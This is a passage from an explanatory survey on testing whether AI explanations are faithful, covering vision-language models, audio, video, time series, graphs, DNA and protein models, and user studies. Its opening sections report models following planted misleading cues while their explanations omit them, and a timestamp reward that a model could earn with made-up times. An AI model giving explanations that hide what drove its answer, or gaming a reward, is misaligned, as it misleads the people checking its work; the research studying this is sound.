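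An explanation can also mention only one of the cues. Qwen2.5-VL made 49 errors when given both a text hint and marks in the picture. Its explanations mentioned only the text hint in 35 cases, only the marks in 3, both in 5 and neither in 6. A test that accepts any mention would pass 43 of these explanations, although 35 of the 43 omit the marks. The model may have been unable to identify the marks, or it may have identified them and left them out. Asking it separately whether the picture contains any marks would help to tell which.

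The fall in silent errors is better supported than the rise in errors. The researchers chose their main comparison after seeing the data, and when they adjusted for all 24 comparisons, the rise of 10 points was no longer clearly different from zero. With the text hint, three of the four models made more errors but fewer silent ones on the coloured shapes. On recoloured photographs, all four made more errors and more silent errors. Adding the hint made the cues stronger as well as easier to mention, so the experiment doesn't show that mentioning a cue causes a model to follow it.

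Asking models to be more open didn't reliably help. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL to list its evidence and acknowledge any cues, silent errors on 40 of the pictures fell from 6 to 0, but the model still chose the endorsed wrong answer for 39 of them. Across 12 combinations of models and tasks, errors rose with the instruction in seven, fell in three and stayed the same in two.

They also ran small tests on three commercial models from 2026. On questions comparing pictures, gpt-6-luna followed the misleading cues in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned them. On the recoloured photographs, it didn't follow them in any of 48 cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them in 20 of 42 cases with the coloured shapes and mentioned a cue every time. The tests are too small to rank the models, but they show that a model's behaviour on one task is a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

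### Corrupting a reasoning step

Some models can zoom in on parts of a picture as they reason. The model writes the coordinates of a rectangle, and a program crops the picture to that area, enlarges it and adds it to the model's input. The reader gets a series of close-ups that seem to show what the answer is based on.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested whether the answers depended on the close-ups. They replaced each close-up with another part of the picture that barely overlapped it, leaving the written reasoning unchanged. Separately, they kept the close-ups and had GPT-4o put one mistake into the written reasoning. They used V* Bench, a set of questions about small objects in large photographs.

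For a model called DeepEyes, the wrong close-ups lowered accuracy by 1.05 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance, while the errors in the text lowered it by 13.09 points. Replacing the close-ups with random noise, or covering the object in them, lowered accuracy by 0.52 points. The researchers conclude that the model largely ignored the visual part of its reasoning.

DeepEyes still had the full photograph and may have found the object there rather than in the close-up, so we shouldn't say that it didn't use the picture. The close-up still fails as an explanation, because a reader would assume that the answer depended on it.

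The written reasoning may also have already stated the answer. If it said "the cart is green", the model could repeat "green" whatever the new close-up showed. A better test would remove any text that names the answer, then hide the object in only the photograph, only the close-up, or both. Suppose accuracy is 89 per cent with the object visible in both images, 88 when it is hidden in the close-up, 86 when it is hidden in the photograph and 35 when it is hidden in both. Either image would then be enough for the model to answer, which would explain why the wrong close-up had little effect. If hiding the object in the photograph alone lowered accuracy to 40 per cent, the close-up would be contributing little.

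The comparison with text is also uneven. GPT-4o had instructions to insert a wrong answer from the question's options, such as "red" for a green cart, while the wrong close-up removed evidence without suggesting a different answer. A close-up with the cart recoloured red would be a fairer match.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues show how much an answer inside a piece of reasoning can matter. They gave Qwen2.5-VL 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues and supplied different text for it to continue from:

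| Text supplied before the answer | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The model's reasoning with the misleading cues | 3 |
| Its reasoning from the same picture without cues | 30 |
| Only its answer from the picture without cues | 38 |
| Its reasoning without cues, with the answer removed | 1 |

Replacing the misled reasoning with the clean version raised the number of correct answers from 3 to 30, but supplying the answer alone worked even better. The clean reasoning barely helped once its answer was removed. A test that edits reasoning should therefore include a version with only the answer, so that the answer's effect isn't mistaken for the effect of the reasoning. The result doesn't show that detailed visual reasoning never helps, because the text left after the editing was mostly general advice on how to approach the question.

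### Training models to use better close-ups

Liu and colleagues blame the poor close-ups on training that rewards a model for zooming in, whether or not it zooms in on the right place. They trained a new model in much the same way as an existing one, Pixel-Reasoner, but with the added reward

bonus = 0.5 × s × m

Here s is 1 if a separate vision-language model can answer the question correctly from the close-ups alone, and 0 otherwise. The value m is the average number of close-up image tokens per attempt, across a group of attempts at the same question, divided by the number in this attempt and capped at 2.

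Suppose the average is 200 tokens. An attempt with a sufficient close-up of 100 tokens gets a bonus of 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1. One with a sufficient close-up of 400 tokens gets 0.25, and one whose close-up misses the object gets nothing. The size term is necessary because the whole photograph is usually sufficient. When the researchers left that term out, the model learned to select the entire picture as its close-up, typically twice.

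| Result on V* Bench | Pixel-Reasoner | DeepEyes | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-ups were enough to answer correctly | 41% | 59% | 76% |
| Accuracy | 85.9% | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Change in accuracy with wrong close-ups | −1.6 points | −1.1 points | −3.7 points |
| Change in accuracy with an error in the text | −8.2 points | −13.1 points | −17.8 points |

The new model's close-ups are much more useful to a person checking the answer. GPT-4o produced the figures in the first row, and human ratings put the three models in the same order. The evidence that the new model relies on its close-ups is weaker. Wrong close-ups had a larger effect than before, but errors in the text still had nearly five times the effect. On two sets of very large photographs, wrong close-ups lowered the new model's accuracy by an average of 0.6 and 1.7 points, and neither drop was clearly different from chance.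 The training therefore improved the accuracy of the evidence shown more than its faithfulness.

### Comparing each claim with the picture

A tester can also compare each claim in an explanation with the picture. This measures accuracy and needs no changes to the model or its input.

In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models with a spot-the-difference game. They made 3,000 pairs of photographs by changing an object's colour, moving it or removing it, so they knew which of the models' claims about the differences were true.

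In one test, models had to say whether two pictures were the same and, separately, whether they were different. Answering "yes" to both is a contradiction. As the differences became harder to find, GPT-4o's contradictions rose from 5.0 to 22.8 per cent of pairs, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 16.5 to 37.5 per cent. The small Qwen2.5-VL's contradictions fell from 23.0 to 12.2 per cent, but this was because it consistently missed the differences. It labelled 90 per cent of the hardest pairs as the same, although every pair contained a difference.

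For pairs with two to five differences, the models first had to count them. The researchers then repeated each model's own count back to it and asked for descriptions. GPT-4o judged whether each description matched a real change, and the score is the share that did:

score = matching descriptions / all descriptions

GPT-4o scored 39.3 per cent. The best model, GLM-4.5V, scored 58.3 per cent, although it had scored 92.5 per cent for how close its counts were to the correct number. Lv and colleagues call this gap "seeing but lying".

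That description goes too far. On this benchmark's mix of pairs, a program that always answered "three" would score between 69 and 77 per cent for its counts without looking at anything, so a good count is weak evidence that a model saw the changes. Repeating the count can also lead a model to invent differences, because one that counted four in a pair with two has to describe two more or contradict itself. The researchers call their score reasoning faithfulness, but it measures accuracy, and a false description may still faithfully report what the model misperceived, like the red leaf in front of the sparrow.

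The score also ignores omissions. A model that finds one of five changes and describes it correctly gets 100 per cent, so readers also need to know the share of real changes that the model found.

Uppaal and colleagues developed a way to check written reasoning about any picture. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, first describes the picture in detail. It then divides the reasoning into steps and labels each one as perception or reasoning. "There are three apples on the table" is perception, while "three plus two is five" is reasoning, and only perception steps can be compared with the picture. The result is

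unfaithful perception rate = inaccurate perception steps / all perception steps

If the reasoning contains ten steps, six of them perception, and two of those six are wrong, the rate is 33 per cent.

Two people labelled 300 examples to check the judge. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.93 for telling perception from reasoning but only 0.69 for deciding whether a perception step was accurate. The method is therefore better suited to comparing models over many pictures than to deciding whether a single claim is true.

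The researchers also used such checks to repair the reasoning as the model wrote it. When a detector found an inaccurate perception step, the model had to rewrite that step before going on. Over 90 per cent of the successful corrections took three attempts or fewer. These are the results for ThinkLite-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters, on a set of difficult visual questions:

| Detector | Inaccurate perception steps | Correct answers |
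|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1% | 32.0% |
| ThinkLite-VL itself | 6.5% | 33.3% |

The two large detectors removed a similar share of the errors, but the answers improved with one and got worse with the other. If the answers had depended closely on the perception steps, correcting those steps should have helped in both cases. Claude Sonnet 4 also did the final scoring, and it may miss the same errors as the closely related Claude 3.7, which would make the best result look better than it is.

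Neither method can detect the problem with the explanation about the robin on the fence, because every claim in it is true. The tester has to change what the claim describes and see whether the model's answer changes.

### Reasoning tied to moments in a recording

Claims about sound are harder to check because a listener has to find the right moment. If an audio-language model writes that a caller "sounds angry", someone may have to play a ten-minute call to judge the claim, whereas "angry from 4:12 to 4:15" lets them play just those three seconds.

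In *Listen First, Then Answer*, Jeong, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) trained models to include such times in their reasoning. They started with about 268,000 examples in which the model had to say when someone spoke a given phrase. They measured the results by the overlap between the predicted and correct stretches, which is the time they share divided by the total time they cover. If a phrase lasts from second 3 to second 6 and the model gives seconds 2 to 5, the stretches share two seconds and cover four, so the overlap is 0.5.

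For Qwen2.5-Omni, a 7-billion-parameter model, the average overlap rose from 0.23 to 0.72, and the share of predictions with an overlap of at least 0.7 rose from 11 to 70 per cent. Before this training, the times in its explanations would have been mostly useless to a listener.

The researchers then trained the model on questions about speech. A correct answer earned a reward of 1. Reasoning with one timestamped passage earned another 0.5, which fell towards 0.1 as the number of passages grew, and reasoning without any earned nothing extra. The extra reward depends on the number of timestamped passages and not on whether the times are correct, so a model could earn it with a made-up time.

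The trained model seems to have done little of this. A separate measure uses a speech recogniser to compare each timestamped passage with the words spoken at that moment. The original model scored 0.27, the trained model 0.56, and a model trained without the timestamp reward 0.22. The measure works for quoted words but is a weak test of claims such as "sounds angry", which depend on the voice.

Training on reasoning with timestamps raised accuracy on one set of speech questions from 70.6 to 74.5 per cent, but training on reasoning without timestamps gave the same result. On a harder set, accuracy rose from 59.9 per cent to 62.9 with ordinary reasoning and 64.6 with timestamps. The main benefit of timestamps on the first set is therefore that people can check the explanation.

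Jeong and colleagues also argue that the timestamps make the model attend more closely to the audio. The share of its attention that went to audio tokens during reasoning rose from 7.9 to 11.4 per cent, but ordinary reasoning training had already raised it to 10.3 per cent. Attention to a sound also doesn't show that the sound affected the answer.

A more direct test would silence the passages that the reasoning cites and, in a separate run, silence other passages of the same length. If removing the cited passages changes the answer in 60 per cent of recordings, and removing the others changes it in 10 per cent, the timestamps point to evidence that the model uses. The tester should also try replacing the passages with something other than silence. The model has to write its reasoning afresh each time, or it may copy the answer from its earlier text.

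### When the reasoning isn't written down

A model can also keep its intermediate steps as internal vectors and write only the answer. This could suit sound, since a vector can hold details of a voice or rhythm that are hard to put into words, but a person can't read those steps.

A tester could still withhold the recording or plant a misleading cue and see how the answer changes. They could no longer count how often the reasoning mentions the cue, correct a false claim about the sound or insert an error into a sentence. Instead, they could replace some of the vectors with those from another recording, much as Che and colleagues did with pictures of dots. If the answer changed to fit the other recording, the vectors must have carried the relevant information, but the tester would still have to work out what they represent.

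Asking the model to explain itself afterwards doesn't supply what is missing, because an explanation written after the answer is fixed can't have been a step towards it. Inserting an error into the explanation wouldn't change the answer, even if the text closely described the real computation.

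## Explaining models of video, time series, graphs and DNA

A pixel means little on its own, and so does a frame of video, a moment in a heart trace, a bond in a molecule or a letter of DNA. Anyone explaining a model of such data still has to choose which parts to score and how to remove them, but the sensible choices differ between types of data.

| Data | Parts to score | Ways to remove a part | Form of the explanation | How to check it |
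|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Stretches of time, or objects followed from frame to frame | Freeze, blur or reorder frames | A marked clip | Freeze or reverse the clip |
| Time series | Moments, frequencies or separate sources | Set a frequency's strength to zero | A chart of scores by frequency | Remove the frequency and rerun the model |
| Graphs | Nodes and the edges between them | Delete them, or swap in a valid alternative | A subgraph | Compare valid graphs with and without it |
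| DNA and proteins | Single letters, or short recurring patterns | Substitute random or neutral letters | Letters drawn to the size of their scores | Change the letters in the model, then in cells |

### Video

A ten-second clip at 30 frames per second has 300 frames. Removing one frame, like removing one pixel from an image, changes the model's output very little, so an explanation has to divide the clip into parts that extend over time. A part could be a half-second stretch or the area an object covers as it moves. A fixed square of the picture works less well because it may contain a hand in one frame and a wall in the next.

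A heatmap can show that a model used the door in a clip labelled "opening a door", but not whether it used the movement. A clip of a door closing has much the same frames in the opposite order. A tester can check whether the model used the movement by repeating one frame throughout the clip, shuffling the frames, or playing them backwards.

Suppose the score for "opening" is 0.90 for the original clip and 0.85 when every frame is replaced with the middle one. The model hardly depends on the movement, and may be relying on a person's posture beside the door. If the score instead falls to 0.45 with the repeated frame, and reversing the clip lowers it to 0.08 while raising the score for "closing" to 0.88, the model responds to the order of the frames.

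Shuffling the frames is harder to interpret because it creates sudden jumps that real footage doesn't contain, and the jumps alone may lower the model's score. Reversing the frames keeps the movement smooth, but only suits actions that look normal backwards. It doesn't suit pouring, for example, because water flowing up into a jug is as unlike the model's training data as shuffled frames are.

### Do robots use their instructions?

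A vision-language-action model uses camera pictures and a written instruction to control a robot's movements. In a familiar scene, the pictures alone may reveal the task, so the robot can succeed without using the instruction.

In October 2026, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, examined two such models, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten tasks and changed the instructions in five ways:

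- replacing a word with a synonym
- replacing a word with a more general one, such as "apple" with "fruit"
- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right"
- naming an object that wasn't in the scene
- deleting the whole instruction

They then ran each model with the altered instruction, but restored the internal activity from the original run at one layer. The effect of that layer is

effect = error with the layer restored − error without restoring it

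where the error is the distance from the movement in the demonstration. If restoring a layer cuts the error from 0.30 to 0.18, the effect is −0.12, so that layer carried information from the instruction that influenced the movement. This method needs a separate run for every layer, so the researchers used a faster estimate based on gradients and checked it on selected layers.

Reversing directions in the instruction had the largest estimated effects in the early layers of both models, and deleting the instruction also had a strong effect. Naming an absent object made little difference. In GR00T, it had almost the same effect as using a synonym, which suggests that the model then relies mostly on what the cameras show.

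The fast estimate was reliable for only one of the models. Its correlation with the exact effects was 0.95 for GR00T but 0.09 for π0.5, where the two methods gave opposite signs for reversed directions. The paper also interprets the signs inconsistently. In one passage, a negative value means that the altered instruction increased the error, but in another it indicates that the alteration helped. The sizes of the exact effects are therefore safer evidence than the signs or the fast estimates.

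Wulff and Cangelosi measured every error against the original demonstration. When "left" in an instruction is changed to "right", a robot that obeys and a robot that is confused both depart from the demonstrated path, so the experiment shows that instructions influence the movements, but not that the models interpret them correctly. Earlier in 2026, Grant, Zhao and Wang found that such models behaved almost normally without an instruction if they received the visual activity from a normal run. Both results can be true, because an instruction may alter the computation without determining whether the task succeeds.

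A direct test would put two plates in the same scene, tell the robot which one to take, and let it finish the task. Suppose it takes the left plate in 96 of 100 runs when told "left". If it still takes the left plate in 90 of 100 runs when told "right", the scene is determining its choice. If it instead takes the right plate in 94 of those runs, it is following the instruction.

### Frequencies that no single moment shows

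A worn bearing may add a faint, regular vibration to a machine. The vibration lasts throughout the recording, so importance scores for single moments spread across all of it and reveal little.

The Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves with different frequencies. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, use it to convert scores for moments into scores for frequencies, without retraining the model. They add a layer in front of the model that turns the waves back into the original signal. The model's output doesn't change, but the scores can now pass one step further back, to the waves:

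Rₖ = Σₙ Rₙ × cₖ(n) / xₙ

Here xₙ is the signal at moment n, Rₙ is that moment's score, and cₖ(n) is the value of wave k then. The formula divides each moment's score among the waves in proportion to what they add to the signal at that moment.

A signal with the four measurements 5, 2, 3, 2 is the sum of a constant level (3, 3, 3, 3), a slow wave (1, 0, −1, 0) and a fast wave (1, −1, 1, −1). If a model adds the first and third measurements, subtracts the other two and divides by four, its output is 1. Each measurement's score is its contribution to that output, so the scores are 1.25, −0.5, 0.75 and −0.5.

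| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the moment | 1.25 | −0.50 | 0.75 | −0.50 | 1 |
| Passed to the constant level | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Passed to the slow wave | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed to the fast wave | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

The scores for moments suggest that the first measurement mattered most. The totals on the right show that the model responds only to the fast wave. The overall total stays at 1, so the conversion neither adds nor loses credit. (If a measurement is zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software adds a tiny constant.)

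Vielhaben and colleagues tested this on artificial signals in which a model had to detect up to four known frequencies. The correct frequencies received 94 per cent of the positive credit, or 80 per cent with heavy noise. With plain gradients, they received about half. Splitting the signal into short windows shows when each frequency occurs, but makes the frequencies less precise. With windows a tenth of the signal's length, the correct frequencies' share fell to 36 per cent.

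They also planted a shortcut by adding low-pitched noise to every spoken "zero" in a set of digit recordings. The resulting classifier answered "zero" for 98 per cent of recordings with this noise, whatever the digit. The main visible difference between its map of moments and a normal classifier's was some credit for the silence before and after the word. The frequency map put the credit below 50 hertz, where the noise was.

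For a heartbeat classifier with 95.3 per cent accuracy, frequency zero scored highest in 44.3 per cent of the test beats. Frequency zero is the average level of the trace, which cardiologists don't look at. The researchers conclude that the classifier had learned a shortcut. That is plausible, but the scores compare each trace with a flat line at zero, which may favour the average level. A more direct test would be to raise or lower whole traces slightly and check whether the labels change.

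### Choosing the right components

Frequency isn't always the best choice. *Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) extends integrated gradients to any reversible way of splitting a signal into components. The method moves from baseline to input by changing the components rather than the values at each moment, and at each step it turns the components back into a signal for the model. Fourier components also have a phase, which the method handles with complex numbers.

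They applied it to a model that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. For one recording, where the estimate was off by 0.93 beats per minute, the map highlighted the frequency of the heartbeat and twice that frequency. For another, where the estimate was off by 26.78 beats per minute, it highlighted frequencies unrelated to the heart, of the kind that arm movements can produce. Such a map could warn a user not to rely on a particular reading.

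Deleting the top 3 per cent of frequencies changed the estimate by 66.39 beats on average, compared with 10.13 for the top 3 per cent of moments. This comparison favours frequencies, because deleting one alters the entire recording. The same paper has a better control in its test on brain recordings, which it splits into sources such as seizure activity and muscle noise. Deleting the highest-scoring source changed the seizure probability by 0.177, while deleting a random one changed it by 0.008.

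Kechris and colleagues warn that a map can look clean even when its components are badly chosen. For example, if a machine fault causes one sharp knock, a Fourier chart spreads it over many frequencies, so the time of the knock would be a better explanation.

Some models have frequencies built in. The first layer of *TFN* (2022), a network for diagnosing machine faults, consists of adjustable filters, so an engineer can see which frequencies pass through, but not what the later layers do with them. To forecast a series, *FreqLens* (2026) adds up one contribution per frequency, so its scores for how much each frequency contributes to that sum are exact. It then combines the sum with a residual, which the scores leave out.

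### Graphs and impossible molecules

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them, such as people and friendships or atoms and bonds. The usual explanation is a subgraph, a small group of nodes and edges that accounts for most of the model's output. For a model that predicts whether a molecule is toxic, the subgraph might be a nitro group, which is one nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms.

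Deleting a friendship from a social network leaves an ordinary network, but deleting a bond from a molecule may leave something that can't exist. For example, chemistry software often marks the carbon atoms in a benzene ring as "aromatic", a property that depends on the closed ring. If the tester deletes one bond, the ring is open but the atoms keep the mark. No such molecule exists, so a fall in the toxicity score may only reflect the strange input. The opposite test, which keeps only one part of the molecule, has the same problem, because a nitro group on its own is missing its bond to the rest of the molecule.

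A chemically valid replacement is safer. Suppose a molecule's toxicity score falls from 0.85 to 0.20 when the tester replaces its nitro group with a hydrogen atom, but only to 0.80 when the tester replaces a different group with hydrogen. The model relies much more on the nitro group. As with images, it is worth trying a second replacement, in this case another harmless group.

### What graph tokens contain

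A graph language model converts a graph into tokens and passes them to a language model along with a question. Agarwal applied the logit lens, which lists the words a token most resembles, to a model that classifies scientific papers in a citation network. In an example, the words and probabilities listed for the graph tokens stayed the same from layer to layer, while those for the text tokens changed.

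Agarwal concludes that the logit lens is of little use for graph tokens. The experiment can't show whether the tokens contain information in a form the lens can't read or contain hardly any information. *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* (2026) found that two graph-tokenizing models attended to graph tokens in all the layers examined, but this doesn't settle the question because attention to the tokens doesn't show that they affected the answer.

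In *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting*, Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied G-Retriever, a system that represents each graph both as one token and as a written description. The tokens for different graphs were almost identical, with cosine similarities of 0.985 to 0.998. The graph encoder's outputs differed far more (0.42 to 0.69), so most of the variation was lost in the projector that converts them into tokens.

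| Percentage of correct answers | ExplaGraphs | SceneGraphs | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal system | 85.6 | 81.4 | 70.3 |
| Token taken from another example | 84.3 | 80.2 | 69.4 |
| System trained with one fixed token for all graphs | 85.6 | 81.4 | 71.3 |
| Written description removed | 66.4 | 30.2 | 41.3 |

Using another graph's token made no clear difference, but setting the token to zero lowered performance by 60 to 82 percentage points. The model needed a token of roughly the usual value, but got its information about the graph from the text. A tester who tried only zero would have wrongly concluded that the graph information in the token was essential.

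Di Francesco and colleagues also developed a training method that keeps the tokens distinct. Some of the new tokens mainly reflected the question or a likely answer, and others held graph information that the model didn't use. Distinct tokens are therefore not enough to show that a model is using the graph.

Other systems do depend on their graph tokens. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, including Agarwal, removed tokens from a system called LLaGA (*When Graph Tokens Sink*, 2026). On one citation network, removing the two tokens with the most extreme internal activity lowered accuracy only from 88.4 to 88.0 per cent, while removing two random tokens from the rest lowered it to 80.5 per cent. The two extreme tokens turned out to be padding, which fills unused places in the input. Ranking tokens by the strength of their activity would therefore have picked out the ones that mattered least.

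### DNA motifs and the BPNet model

DNA is a sequence of four chemical bases, written A, C, G and T. Proteins called transcription factors attach to short patterns in it, known as motifs, and help switch genes on or off. *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax* (Avsec, Weilert and colleagues, 2021) describes BPNet, a neural network that takes 1,000 bases and predicts where four of these proteins (Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4) bind in mouse stem cells. BPNet predicts the positions about as accurately as a repeat of the experiment that measures binding would.

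A single attribution shows which bases mattered in one sequence. To find general patterns, the researchers combined many of them:

1. Score every base in every sequence by tracing the prediction back through the network.
2. Cut out the short stretches with high scores.
3. Align similar stretches and sort them into groups.
4. Average the scores at each position within a group. The result is the motif.

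Averaging scores gives a different result from counting letters. Suppose all 100 stretches in a group have a G in one position and a T in the next, but the average scores are 0.02 for the G and 0.60 for the T. A chart of letter counts would show both at full height, while a chart of scores would show a tall T and almost no G. The difference matters because the genome contains many near-identical copies of old virus-like sequences. Of the 51 motifs found, 18 were unusually long, mostly because of such copies, and the scores showed which short part of each affected the predicted binding.

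DNA has no blank base, so removing a motif means replacing it. Avsec and colleagues replaced motifs with random bases. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* instead replaces each base with the one whose estimated contribution is closest to zero.

Avsec and colleagues added and replaced motifs, and found that a nearby Sox2 motif raised the predicted binding of Nanog, but a nearby Nanog motif didn't raise the predicted binding of Sox2. They then tested this in living cells by using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change two bases in either the Sox2 or the Nanog motif of one region. They measured binding in three separately grown cell lines for each change.

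| Motif changed in the cells | Sox2 binding | Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sox2 | Lost at the motif | Almost lost near the change, and weaker at the Nanog motif |
| Nanog | No noticeable change | Lost at the motif and weaker nearby |

The results matched BPNet's predictions, including the one-way influence of Sox2 on Nanog.

### What a laboratory test confirms

The CRISPR experiment confirms that these bases affect binding in cells. It can't show that BPNet used them, because the cells don't contain BPNet. That evidence comes from making the same change in the model's input. The two tests can disagree:

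| Change in the model's input | Same change in cells | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction falls | Binding falls | The model and the cells both depend on the bases |
| Prediction falls | Binding stays the same | The explanation is faithful, but the model is wrong about the biology |
| Prediction stays the same | Binding falls | The bases matter in cells, but the model didn't need them |

BPNet's predictions fell along with the binding, so in this region the model and the cells both depended on the bases. The researchers chose the region because it contained both motifs, and one region can't show how often the rule holds elsewhere.

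A laboratory test may also have the same bias as the model. *ChromBPNet* describes models that predict how accessible DNA is, trained on experiments in which an enzyme cuts the accessible parts. The enzyme cuts some sequences more readily than others, and the uncorrected scores highlighted those sequences alongside real motifs. The scores were probably faithful to the model, since a model can learn the enzyme's bias. Changing those sequences in cells and measuring with the same enzyme could then appear to confirm a motif that has no role in the cell. A measurement that doesn't use the enzyme would avoid this. *JASPAR 2026*, a public collection of binding motifs, now includes motifs from BPNet models for 240 human transcription factors, but only those motifs that experiments outside cells independently support.

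### Features in protein models

Protein language models learn from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features in these models. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched known concepts, such as the places where other molecules attach. Biohub's *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* presents 16,384 features from a newer model, ESMC. According to Biohub, an automated system names these features by comparing them with protein databases. The names can therefore describe only biology already on record.

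In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used these features to sort 4,868 microbial enzymes into 161 classes. A simple classifier given only a list of each protein's 64 most active features was right 78.9 per cent of the time. BLASTp, a standard search for similar known sequences, was right 80.5 per cent of the time. Adding the features' strengths raised the classifier's accuracy to 85.6 per cent. The classifier also gave an answer for the 12.6 per cent of proteins for which BLASTp found no match.

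The features clearly contain information about what enzymes do, but their names explain less than the classifier's accuracy suggests. For hydrolases, enzymes that split molecules using water, the most informative feature has a fitting name, which describes the shape of the active site. But by the paper's figures, this feature supplies less than 5 per cent of the information needed to tell hydrolases from other enzymes. The classifier must be combining many weak clues, some of which may only show which family a protein belongs to. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025) found both general and family-specific features in an earlier protein model. Hu and colleagues also list 169,859 possible unknown enzymes, but they selected these using database keywords rather than the features, and haven't tested them in a laboratory.

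A feature's name may not match its behavior on new sequences either. Evo 2, a model of DNA, has a feature named after prophages, which are viruses that have inserted themselves into bacterial DNA. When *LAMBDA* tested this feature on other genomes, the feature marked the prophages clearly in some and produced noise in others.

*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests features by changing them in the language model behind ESMFold, which predicts a protein's shape. The review *Steering generative models for protein design* reports that such changes shifted the predicted shapes towards more water-repellent ones. It also reports that another team steered a protein generator towards more active versions of a starch-digesting enzyme.

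Suppose a laboratory finds that enzymes made by strengthening a model's "active site" feature work twice as fast. This confirms that the enzymes are better, but the feature might have made them more stable without changing the active site. Comparing the active sites of the old and new enzymes would test whether the feature is named correctly. Strengthening random features by the same amount would show whether this particular feature was responsible.

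## Testing whether people learn from an explanation

An explanation can be faithful to a model and still teach its user nothing. A heatmap might correctly mark a robin's breast without making the user any better at guessing what the bird-watching app will call the next photograph. To find out whether people learn anything, researchers give them a task, usually one of these:

| Task | What participants do | What success supports |
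|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Guess the model's output for a new input | They learned something about how the model behaves |
| Error detection | Accept or reject a particular output | The explanation helps people tell right outputs from wrong ones |
| Bias detection | Look for a shortcut that the researchers planted | The explanation helps auditors find faults of that kind |
| Assisted decision | Classify the input themselves, with the model's help | The explanation improves decisions in that setting |

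Success at one task is weak evidence of success at the others. Someone who learns that a classifier labels any animal in snow "wolf" may predict its outputs perfectly but be no better at recognising wolves. Better decisions also don't show that an explanation was faithful, because a heatmap may help a radiologist by drawing attention to a shadow on the lung that the model never used.

### Predicting what an image classifier will do

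In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. Alongside each photograph, participants saw 12 similar training images with the network's results: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw a heatmap for each example, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. Nobody saw a heatmap for the photograph they were judging, so participants had to apply what they had learned from the examples. Half of those with heatmaps and half of those without also saw the network's numerical scores, which made no clear difference.

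Participants with heatmaps were right 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for those without (p = 0.045). Over 14 photographs, that is less than one extra correct answer per person. Across both groups, participants were right for 79.4 per cent of the network's correct detections, but only 46.9 per cent of its false alarms and 36.7 per cent of its misses. They expected the network to be right 67.3 per cent of the time, but it was right for only six of the 14 photographs.

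The test also had no photographs in which the network correctly found no animal. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71 per cent, well above the 60.7 per cent average with heatmaps. The comparison between the groups is still fair, because both saw the same photographs, but the heatmap group's score is not evidence of much understanding.

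The heatmaps did change what participants noticed. When asked what the network was sensitive to, participants with heatmaps mostly named things with a location, such as legs or outlines (83.9 per cent of the features they mentioned, against 54.6 per cent without heatmaps), and mentioned background and colour less often. This could be a disadvantage if the network depends on something like brightness, which a heatmap can't show.

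These heatmaps may not have been fully faithful, so a better method might have taught participants more. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 people and a simulated classifier whose rule the researchers knew. Participants saw charts of signals, each with one stretch highlighted. The highlight overlapped the correct stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, depending on the participant's group. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the classifier's output for 20 more.

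Participants predicted less accurately at 70 and 55 per cent than at 100, but no less accurately at 55 than at 70. The comparison between 85 and 100 was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants predicted well, and some of those described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used. A small improvement in a heatmap's faithfulness may therefore make no difference to its users.

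### Which tasks benefit from heatmaps

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps from 52 publications. Of the 47 studies that compared heatmaps with no explanation, 55 per cent found a benefit, 30 per cent found a cost and 70 per cent found no effect. The figures add up to more than 100 because one study can report different results for different conditions. The results depended heavily on the task:

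| Task | Effect of heatmaps |
|---|---|
| Finding a bias or bug in the model | Usually helped |
| Learning how the model tells similar classes apart | Helped in both studies |
| Understanding why the model confuses similar classes | Didn't help |
| Classifying images, whether easy or difficult | Rarely helped |
| Learning to classify, with heatmaps as feedback | Helped |

Müller's explanation is that a heatmap shows where the evidence is, so it helps when the location gives the answer. If a classifier recognises wolves by snow, a highlighted patch of snow reveals the problem. But if a classifier confuses two similar species of fox, the heatmap may highlight the fox in both cases, and the user doesn't learn why the classifier confuses them.

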